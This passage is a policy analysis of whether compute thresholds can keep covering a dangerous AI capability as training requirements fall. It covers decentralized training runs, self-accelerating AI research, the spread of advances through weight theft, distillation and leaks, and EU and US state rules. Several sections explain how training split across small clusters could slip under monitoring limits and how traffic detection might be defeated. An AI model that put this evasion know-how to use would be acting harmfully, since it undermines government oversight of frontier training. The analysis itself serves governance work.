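A site that trains alone for many steps drifts away from the others, and averaging models that have drifted apart wastes some of their work. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs another factor of 1.5, then the extra compute needed with n sites is

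loss factor = 1.5^(log₈ n)

This gives about 6 for 10,000 sites. The formula extends results from a few sites to thousands, so the true loss could be quite different.

It still gives a rough idea of how many small clusters the worked example would need. With no efficiency loss, 5,000 clusters of 16 H100s could deliver 10^27 FLOP in a year. With the loss, it would take about 39,000, because each added cluster also makes the others less efficient. Those clusters would contain about 630,000 chips, eight times as many as a single data centre would need for the same run, and the chips would cost about $20 billion. Nobody could buy that many discreetly, so scattered training is not a practical way to avoid monitoring when the capability first appears, but it becomes one as the requirement falls.

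Rahman models smaller runs and finds that linked clusters below the monitoring limit could exceed existing and proposed thresholds, though at a higher cost. He recommends tracking chips and limiting the memory of unregistered clusters. His analysis assumes that the developer has enough good training data, and it extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 copies of the AI model. The general finding seems more reliable than any particular cost estimate.

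### Decoupled DiLoCo and the largest companies

The original DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one. Google researchers remove this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each site, or learner, trains at its own speed and sends parts of its model to a central program in the background. Once updates from a minimum number of learners have arrived, the program waits briefly for late ones and then combines them, giving more weight to learners that have processed more text. If one learner fails, the others keep training, and it receives the updates it missed when it returns.

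Splitting a training run into separate learners is mainly meant to make very large runs more reliable. If a chip fails once a year on average, a system of 2.4 million chips has a failure every 13 seconds. In simulations of such a system, conventional training that can continue on the remaining chips after a failure used only 40% of the available capacity for useful work. Splitting the system into 16 learners raised this to 86%. At 150,000 chips, splitting raised it only from 88% to 99%. The failures and most of the chips were simulated, and the real experiments used only thousands of chips.

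According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. These links are far slower than those inside a data centre but much faster than a home connection.

Large companies have good reasons to spread a training run across several sites, because it is hard to get enough electricity for a giant cluster in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that a large pretraining run doesn't need to happen at a single site. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres and that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to connect its own. A government can still count the total compute of such a run with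 little difficulty, since every site is large and has a known owner. But a rule that looks at each site separately could miss the run, because no single site has to supply all the compute.

### The largest public runs

Several companies have trained models over the internet with outside participants. The table shows the largest runs and two smaller ones that used unusual hardware. The compute figures come from the rule of thumb.

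| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | at most 20 sites at once, each with 8 or more B200s |
| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | approved participants only |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 sites, each with 8 H100s |
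| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | mostly the company's own chips |
| Node0-7.5B (2025) | 7.5 billion | 37 billion | 1.6 × 10^21 | over 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 48 single A100s in 5 data centres |

Covenant-72B used as much compute as one cluster of 16 H100s would deliver in 2.4 years. Compared with Covenant-72B, Grok 4 probably took about a thousand times as much compute in 2025, and the worked example takes about two thousand times as much. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, Covenant-72B did about as well as Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023 that trained on almost twice as much text. Training over the internet can therefore produce a sound model, though the better data available by 2026 probably made up for some of the performance lost by training this way. Each site had the capacity of about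 18 H100s, just large enough to need monitoring under the draft treaty.

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in decentralized runs has grown about 20x a year since 2020, compared with 5x a year for frontier models. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade. The public runs of 2026 have not kept to the 20x pace, since Covenant-72B is within the range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP that Epoch AI had already given for 2025.

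But a ban can fail long before decentralized runs reach the frontier, because they only need as much compute as a dangerous capability requires, and that amount is falling. If it falls 10x a year, the requirement in the worked example drops to Covenant-72B's training compute after 3.3 years, even if decentralized runs stop growing. If they grow 20x a year, they reach the requirement after about 17 months.

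### What holds scattered training back

Memory at each site is a technical barrier. In DiLoCo and similar methods, every site holds the whole model, so the model can be no larger than the smallest site can hold. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, estimates that a site able to join the Covenant run costs about $50 an hour, which excludes almost everyone. His company, Macrocosmos, instead splits the model so that each of 16 chips holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. Macrocosmos reports that Orion-100B trained about 65% as fast as it would have with all the chips in one place.

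But the company stopped the run after two days to save money. At 9,000 tokens per second, reaching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would take nearly four years. Orion-100B therefore shows that a large model can train in pieces over the internet, but not that anyone can complete such a run. Other researchers are working on the same barrier. For example, *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less memory at each site.

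Coordination also wastes compute. Pluralis, the company behind Node0-7.5B and Pluralis-8B, had to build its own software to handle mixed hardware and machines that drop out. In the Pluralis-8B run, the chips achieved 20.5% of their peak speed, according to Pluralis, compared with 40% in a conventional setup. An open network also has to guard against participants who submit bad or copied work. The Covenant run averaged 24.4 active participants per step but used updates from only 16.9. A company or state that owned all the sites would avoid the problem of bad or copied work, but not the others.

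Finding willing participants may be the hardest part of running a volunteer project. The 1,700 GPUs in Node0-7.5B together did about as much work as 16 H100s would do in three days. Pluralis itself supplied 92% of the compute for Pluralis-8B. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the company's newer 13-billion-parameter run as a systems test, and that run covered only 62 billion tokens. The largest data centre in late 2025 held less than 2% of the world's AI compute, so there are plenty of chips elsewhere, but their owners need a reason to contribute.

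Epoch AI estimates from two older networks that decentralized training networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak, enough for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin, which pays its participants, has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth near 3,000-fold seems unlikely unless participants earn money from the model, and it is hard to charge for an open-weight model.

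These limits apply even without government monitoring, though research is weakening the technical ones. Other limits depend on monitoring. The draft treaty allows a single site with 16 chips, so inspectors have to link it to other sites before they can act. Cloud providers can help when the chips are rented. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but does worse when a developer spreads a run over several providers, because each sees only its own part. Large sites can be found by their electricity use, but this doesn't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

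Network bandwidth once limited training across scattered sites, but the question is increasingly whether the traffic can be detected. The Covenant run kept each site within 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which many business connections can provide. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns, but warns that a competent adversary might defeat this, in which case intelligence agencies would have to find the sites. He also considers capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would reinforce the strongest technical barrier, and lowering the limit on their size, which would make scattered runs less efficient but give inspectors more clusters to find.

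## Converting yearly rates into weeks during a takeoff

If AI research ran ten times faster than usual, the training compute needed in the worked example could fall below 10^25 FLOP in six weeks to five months, instead of one to four years. But the fastest pace measured so far is about twice that of a year earlier. A company's new methods also don't help outsiders until those methods spread, and even then outsiders need chips and time to train.

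### The wait at a faster pace

If progress speeds up by a factor s, the wait becomes s times shorter:

t = ln G ÷ (s × ln g)

Here G is the total fall in required compute and g is the ordinary yearly rate. With s = 10, one year brings as much progress as ten ordinary years. If the requirement ordinarily falls tenfold each year, it would then fall tenfold about every five weeks.

| Fall in required compute | Ordinary yearly rate | Ordinary pace | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
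|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold, from 10^27 to 10^25 FLOP | 3x | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 5 months |
| | 10x | 2 years | 1 year | 10 weeks |
| | 60x | 1.1 years | 6.7 months | 6 weeks |
| 5,000-fold, to a year's output of 16 H100s | 3x | 7.8 years | 3.9 years | 9 months |
| | 10x | 3.7 years | 1.8 years | 4.4 months |
| | 60x | 2.1 years | 12.5 months | 2.5 months |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP stops covering the capability sooner. If compute requirements fall at ten times their ordinary pace, this takes 11 weeks when the ordinary rate is 3x a year, five weeks when it is 10x and three weeks when it is 60x.

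The speed-up affects the result more than anything else. Raising it from one to ten divides every wait by ten, while going from the lowest yearly rate to the highest divides it by only 3.7. The speed-up also has the least evidence behind it, since the yearly rates at least describe past progress.

The last column assumes that research is already running at ten times the ordinary pace when the dangerous capability appears. The speed-up could instead be twofold on that day and grow by a constant percentage each month, reaching tenfold a year later. In that case, if compute requirements fall 10x a year at the ordinary pace, the hundredfold fall takes about seven months instead of ten weeks.

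A tenfold speed-up also can't last very long. After a year, the requirement would be 10^17 FLOP, which a single H100 performs in about four minutes. Progress would surely meet some limit before that. But the speed-up only has to last ten weeks for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to fail.

### How research could speed itself up

A large speed-up could come from a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research, the research makes AI more efficient, and the same chips can then do more research. If this loop keeps accelerating progress without more chips or people, it is a software intelligence explosion. The obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. For example, developers have already removed most of the duplicated text from their training data, and they can't get that gain again.

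Economists test which effect is stronger by asking whether doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency. They measure this with the returns to research, r, where each such doubling multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and r is 1.2. Doubling cumulative research then multiplies efficiency by 2^1.2, or 2.3, so the same chips do 2.3 times as much research per month. The next doubling requires twice as much research but takes only 2 ÷ 2.3, or 87%, as long. Each later doubling is also quicker than the one before, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.74-fold with each doubling, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before and progress slows.

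Returns slightly above one would pass this test without producing a tenfold speed-up in any useful time. Each doubling of cumulative research raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^(r − 1). A tenfold faster pace therefore requires efficiency to have risen by a factor of

10^(r ÷ (r − 1))

For the pace to increase tenfold, efficiency would have to rise 100-fold if r = 2 and 1,000-fold if r = 1.5. If r = 1.07, it would have to rise by a factor of more than 10^15, which is unrealistic.

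Research could reach a tenfold pace sooner if effort increased suddenly, when a company first hands most of its research to AI and can run far more AI researchers than it has human ones. But researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41%, a tenfold speed-up takes a hundredfold increase in effort. The company would also need enough chips to run the experiments.

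### Whether the loop sustains itself

Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, estimated the returns in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). His model has two conditions. AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough that the tasks left to humans don't hold everything up. It also has to become efficient quickly enough that a fixed stock of chips isn't spread ever more thinly over the tasks AI has taken over.

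For efficiency, he estimates returns by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in the work AI does per unit of compute (about 2.5x) by the logarithm of yearly growth in research staff at leading companies (about 2.4x). This gives 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

To measure how AI takes over tasks, he uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software. He estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still requires humans. These estimates give returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

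Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published ranges, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns that this is not a probability, because the inputs are noisy and describe past AI development. The simulations are more useful for showing what an explosion depends on. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of them. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

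If the rate were 10x a year instead of 2.5x, the returns would be about 2.7. Epoch AI's essay makes a similar point about older estimates that assumed 3x. But the fast rates partly reflect models that learned from stronger ones, and the leading company has no stronger model to learn from. So the 10x rate is a reasonable guide to how quickly followers catch up, but it is probably too high for this test.

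In September 2026, Tom Cunningham and colleagues reached a more sceptical result in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask how much more research a company gets done when its model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points. If each point raised research productivity by 15%, 6.5 points would raise it about 2.5-fold, roughly enough to produce the next gain of the same size. So 15% per point is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

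To estimate the actual figure, they compared two Claude models 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers reported no clear benefit from AI at the start of that period, but said it made them four times as productive by the end. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, though the team thinks fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough but is getting stronger.

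The two results are less contradictory than they look. Both put the return to research close to one. Tadepalli asks where present trends lead once AI does nearly all research tasks, while the 9% is what AI adds today. A feedback loop that is too weak now could become strong enough as AI takes on more of the research.

Neither calculation shows whether a company could accelerate without more compute for training and experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute used for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any human, which would make an explosion more likely.

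If new methods save more in larger runs, the loop could stall on a fixed stock of chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods don't help until training compute grows. As a counterargument, the paper suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were building ever larger ones, and that AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods suited to that amount. If so, a legal cap on compute would push research toward methods that work below the cap.

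An experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives another reason for doubt. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found cheap improvements at first, but performance levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding gains at about $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of how newer agents would do.

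*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) expects that such limits would eventually turn accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve, but says nobody knows when. The Epoch AI essay leans against a dramatic acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. Its best guess for the ordinary pace is 10x, or one order of magnitude, a year, so this would be five times as fast. At a steady rate, it would produce the hundredfold fall in about five months.

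### What companies have measured so far

The most detailed outside evidence on an actual speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

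Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR gives an overall range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders can't check that share because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The estimate also depends on Anthropic's unreleased models, which raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue that capability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise grew at the old rate. The speed-up was still partly unexpected, since Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

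Faster progress on benchmarks doesn't by itself prove that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind of model that the feedback loop did not produce. According to Rodriguez, METR considered a research breakthrough, new data and a hiring spree as causes of the acceleration at Anthropic, and found that they might have started it but could not explain why it lasted.

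Software progress at Anthropic may have sped up by a factor of more than 1.9. Capability grows through both training compute and software, so if only software accelerated, it has to account for the whole increase. Suppose training compute kept growing 4.5x a year and software had been improving at 10x a year. For total progress to become 1.9 times as fast, software progress would have to become about 2.5 times as fast. This correction is rough because it assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of the product of compute and software efficiency.

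Other measures show larger gains but are less informative. The Indian Express writes that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A doubling would pass the test of 15% per index point if the newer model scored less than five points higher. But these figures come from informal polls and interviews, and a company whose staff were really 12 times as productive should be progressing much more than twice as fast, unless experiments or something else held it back. METR did not see evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. It seems more likely that people overestimate the help they get, or that the help applies mostly to tasks that were not limiting progress.

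Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports another of the company's figures. Anthropic calculated it by sorting its research into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each one. The figure tracks who does the work, and a company could automate a quarter of its research without speeding up the rest. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds AI useful for research, but the share measures spending rather than research progress.

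Anthropic has since decided that it meets one of its own warning thresholds, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company bases this decision on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

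A twofold speed-up is therefore well supported for one company, and the table's middle column describes late 2026 better than the ordinary-pace column does, provided followers benefit as much as the leader. There is no comparable evidence for a tenfold speed-up. It would take much higher returns than Tadepalli's central estimate, or a large jump in research effort that experiments don't hold back. Both are possible, so a government should plan for a tenfold speed-up but not expect one.

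### Four ways for an advance to reach outsiders

When a leading company finds a better method, it immediately needs less compute and could train another dangerous model below the threshold. Everyone else needs less compute only once the method or the model reaches them. The four main routes by which this happens differ greatly in speed. The times below are rough judgements and assume the outsider already has enough chips.

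| Route | What the outsider still has to do | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Released or stolen weights | Copy the file and run it | Hours to days |
| Distillation | Collect answers and train a student | Days or weeks for a narrow skill, months for broad ability |
| Leaked methods | Rebuild the software and data, then train | Weeks to months |
| Independent rediscovery | Find the methods, test them, then train | Months to years |

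**Weights.** At 16 bits per parameter, the model in the worked example is a 2,000 GB file. A one-gigabit-per-second connection transfers it in four and a half hours, or a 4-bit version in just over an hour. The recipient needs no new methods and no training run, so faster AI research doesn't speed up this route. But a takeoff makes theft more serious, because each stolen model is further ahead of what outsiders already have.

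A developer running 1,000 conversations at once, each producing 50 tokens per second, would need less than a day to collect 4 billion tokens, which was enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Collecting 400 billion tokens, the upper estimate for what Moonshot and MiniMax together took from Claude, would take three months, or nine days with ten times as many conversations. Training can also be short, at least for a narrow skill.

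Distillation is slower if the leading company keeps its best models to itself. The Indian Express reports that the internal models in METR's assessment finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November. At ten times the ordinary pace, a three-month delay would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress, so outsiders might be copying models that were long out of date. Keeping models unreleased doesn't stop a thief or an employee with access from taking them.

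Outsiders can learn a method without getting the model, through an employee who changes jobs, a published paper or stolen code. Anthropic withholds what drives its speed-up partly because of this risk. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that Anthropic also has a commercial reason for secrecy.

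An outsider who learns from a leak which methods worked can skip most of the experiments needed to find them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. A description of one method helps less if the leader's advantage consists of hundreds of small changes and a large private dataset. A thief who takes all the code and data gets the whole advantage, but still has to train a model.

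**Independent rediscovery.** Without help from the leader, outsiders have to repeat the research. Released AI models could speed up their work, but they have fewer chips to run those models on. A cluster of 16 H100s could run about 80 copies of the model in the worked example, with no capacity left for experiments, while the chips that trained the model could run about a million. If outsiders progress at the ordinary pace and nothing leaks, the first column of the timing table applies to them, even while the leader moves ten times faster.

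These routes often overlap. Epoch AI's essay suggests that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months through general software progress and perhaps a lot of distillation. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leaders by four to seven months, but that lag was observed during a period of ordinary or modestly faster progress. In a takeoff, it could shrink because AI also helps the followers, or grow because the leaders release less. There is little evidence either way.

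### Chips and training time

Software can't shorten the time it takes to build a data centre. An outsider who already has chips, or can rent them, might start immediately. Anyone who has to buy and install a large cluster will probably need months, and a short takeoff could be over by then. Tadepalli keeps the stock of chips fixed in his model for this reason.

Training takes time as well, and the timing table leaves this out. Its last three rows give the date when 16 H100s could train the model in one year. But waiting longer and then doing a shorter run can bring the finish forward, as in the earlier example of a 10^24 FLOP run. If the requirement falls at a constant rate, the best length for the run, in years, is

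run length = 1 ÷ (s × ln g)

Each day of waiting saves more than a day of training until the run is this short, and less than a day after that. At 10x a year, the best run lasts about five months at the ordinary pace and 16 days at ten times that pace. Adding the best wait to the best run gives the earliest date on which a cluster of 16 H100s could finish an equal model from scratch:

| Ordinary yearly rate | Earliest finish at the ordinary pace | At ten times the pace |
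|---|---|---|
| 3x | 8.7 years | 13 months |
| 10x | 4.5 years | 6.6 months |
| 60x | 2.7 years | 3.9 months |

So a cluster this small needs almost four months even at the highest rate, with a tenfold speed-up and every new method available to outsiders the day it is discovered. If new methods save less compute in small runs, the cluster finishes later or not at all.

Larger clusters can finish much sooner. Suppose an outsider wants an equal model within eight weeks of the capability's first appearance, under the same generous assumptions. If compute requirements fall 10x a year, the best plan is to wait almost six weeks and then train for 16 days on about 145,000 H100s. If they fall 60x a year, a nine-day run on about 17,000 H100s is enough. Only a large company or a government has that many chips in one place, and splitting 17,000 chips into clusters of 16 would take more than a thousand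 sites. The run at 60x would use only 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10^25, but it would still need a data centre that is easy to find.

A threshold on training compute could therefore fail in weeks for a developer with access to such a data centre, while a limit on cluster size still works. At the 10x rate, the compute requirement falls below 10^25 FLOP in ten weeks. The training run then takes another four weeks on about 10,000 H100s, for a total of about 14 weeks. If the methods take four months to spread, the total rises to more than seven months.

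### When a threshold fails within weeks

The claim that a takeoff could defeat compute controls "within weeks" is easiest to defend when it refers to running a model whose weights are already available. Running such a model takes hours or days on one server and doesn't require a takeoff.

It is also plausible when someone further trains an open-weight model that falls just short of the dangerous capability. This case becomes more common if a takeoff keeps producing stronger open-weight models.

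Training an equally capable model from scratch below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is harder. The compute requirement falls that far in weeks only if research is running at about ten times the ordinary pace when the capability appears and the yearly rate is in the middle or upper part of the range. The developer must also get the new methods almost immediately and already control thousands of chips. The leading companies meet these last two conditions and most outsiders do not, so the leading companies are the most likely to train such a model below the threshold within a few months.

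On small, unmonitored hardware, the calculation gives a wait of four to 13 months, even with a tenfold speed-up and instant spread. Shortening the wait to weeks would require a speed-up well beyond tenfold, or a single discovery that cut the requirement by several orders of magnitude. Both are possible, but no measurement so far points to a speed-up of that size. METR measured close to twice the ordinary pace at Anthropic, and doubling the pace is a more realistic basis for planning today. At that pace, the wait for the same cluster would be about 2.4 years at the 10x rate.

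## Testing the thresholds now in force or proposed

The European Union, California and New York set their thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, so all three laws would cover the first dangerous model in the worked example, which takes 10^27 FLOP to train. At the middle rate of decline in compute requirements, equally capable models drop below those thresholds after one or two years, depending on the threshold, or after five to ten weeks if research runs ten times faster. Changing a threshold usually takes three months or more, which is fast enough at today's pace but too slow in a fast takeoff.

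| Rule | Threshold | Distilled models | Further-trained models | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | the teacher's own training is not mentioned | the modifier has duties above a third of the original compute | the Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | no special clause | later training adds to the original total | each state's legislature |
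| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | ban above 10^24 FLOP, approval from 10^22 | same limits as other runs | ban above 10^23 FLOP | at first, the US and China |
| US chip export controls | performance of the chip | not covered | not covered | the US Commerce Department |

Quantization doesn't change whether the first three rules cover a model, because rounding a model's parameters doesn't change how much compute was used to train it. But the duties in the EU and state laws apply to developers, so they don't restrain someone who downloads a 4-bit copy and runs it.

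### The EU's 10^25 presumption

Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so classed as a model with systemic risk. Its provider, usually its developer, must then test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

*Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. The notice may therefore be due before training ends, as Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). The provider can argue that its model is exceptionally harmless, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. Crossing the threshold starts an examination but doesn't make the model illegal.

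Under *Recital 111*, the EU's compute count includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text that an AI model wrote. A teacher's answers for a student are synthetic data, so the compute used to generate them should count. But the earlier estimate for generating 400 billion tokens, 8 × 10^23 FLOP, is 8% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If compute requirements fall 10x a year, counting it would keep a student above the threshold for only about two weeks longer. The recital doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher.

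Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model by training it further becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties for such models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

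A third is a very high bar. In the worked example it is 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP. The chat training of Covenant-72B used only 1.3% as many tokens as its pretraining. The same share of the example's 10^27 FLOP is 1.3 × 10^25, which exceeds the EU's threshold for a whole model but is 26 times too small to make the modifier a provider. The law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that, according to the guidelines, few current modifications are expected to qualify.

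If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, Freshfields writes, the limit for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^24. The same modification would use about four times that limit. A developer that publishes its training compute can therefore raise the limit for everyone who modifies its model, in this case by a factor of 100.

### Changing the EU's number

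Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as algorithmic improvements. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. Under Article 97, the Commission first consults experts from the member states, then adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Either can block the act within three months or extend that period by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both declare early that they won't object.

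Deciding to start the legal procedure has taken longer than the procedure itself. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) of the news service MLex reported that the Commission would brief member states in September on plans to update the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in late November 2026, 16 months after the first of these reports. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10-fold a year, it falls about 21-fold in that time.

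France and Germany also want to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Falling compute requirements seem to be a reason to lower it instead. An EU official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said both that many models probably exceed the threshold and that DeepSeek has reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

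The disagreement is partly about which models the threshold is meant to identify. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the most advanced models each year, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But the same amount of compute also produces a more capable model each year, so a threshold meant to identify every model with a particular dangerous capability has to fall. Heim and Koessler would raise a threshold if the models it covers turn out to be harmless or if it starts to burden many small developers, and would lower it as algorithms become more efficient.

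At the middle rate, raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would cut the time it covers the capability in the worked example from two years to one.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can designate an individual model as having systemic risk without waiting for a new threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria that include the model's size, its training data and the kinds of input it accepts. Recital 111 adds the model's autonomy, its number of users and the tools it can use. Designation doesn't require a three-month objection period, and the provider can't ask for a reassessment until six months after the designation.

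This is the EU's best answer to distillation, because a student model's abilities can justify designation even if its training compute doesn't. But the Commission has to find the model first, and the model's capabilities or impact must match those of the most advanced models. If a developer reproduces the dangerous capability with less than 10^25 FLOP two years after it first appeared, the most advanced models will probably be well ahead by then, and the copy may no longer match them. The Commission could still rely on the copy's impact if many people use it, but a model used by a few criminals would be hard to designate on either ground.

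Staffing limits how many models the EU can examine. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The unit also depends heavily on what companies tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November that asks the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, including those about compute. A unit of this size can handle the few companies with the largest runs, but it would have trouble with the hundreds of small developers it would face as compute requirements fall.

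### The 10^26 definitions in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. This total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A further-trained version of the model in the worked example would therefore stay above the threshold, however little compute the extra training took. It is less clear whether a company that did only the last 1% of the training counts as the model's developer.

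New York's RAISE Act originally included a second way for a model to count as a frontier model, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). A model also qualified if it was trained by knowledge distillation from a model above 10^26 operations and the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The law defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

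Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that New York's amended law dropped the distillation clause and a requirement that an ordinary frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute. The final version covers the same models as California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

The dropped clause would have kept distilled models covered for much longer. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24. With requirements falling 3x a year and a copying factor of 5, a distilled model with the dangerous capability drops below 10^26 FLOP after 7.6 months but stays above 7 × 10^24 for about three years. At ten times the ordinary pace, the clause would have extended coverage from about three weeks to three and a half months.

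The clause also had weaknesses. As chips get cheaper, $5 million buys more operations, so the clause would have missed larger and larger runs. The definition also excluded a student model as big as its teacher and, arguably, one that had learned only a single dangerous skill. As the dispute over Kimi K3 showed, outsiders can rarely prove what a model learned from, though a regulator with access to the developer's records would have a better chance.

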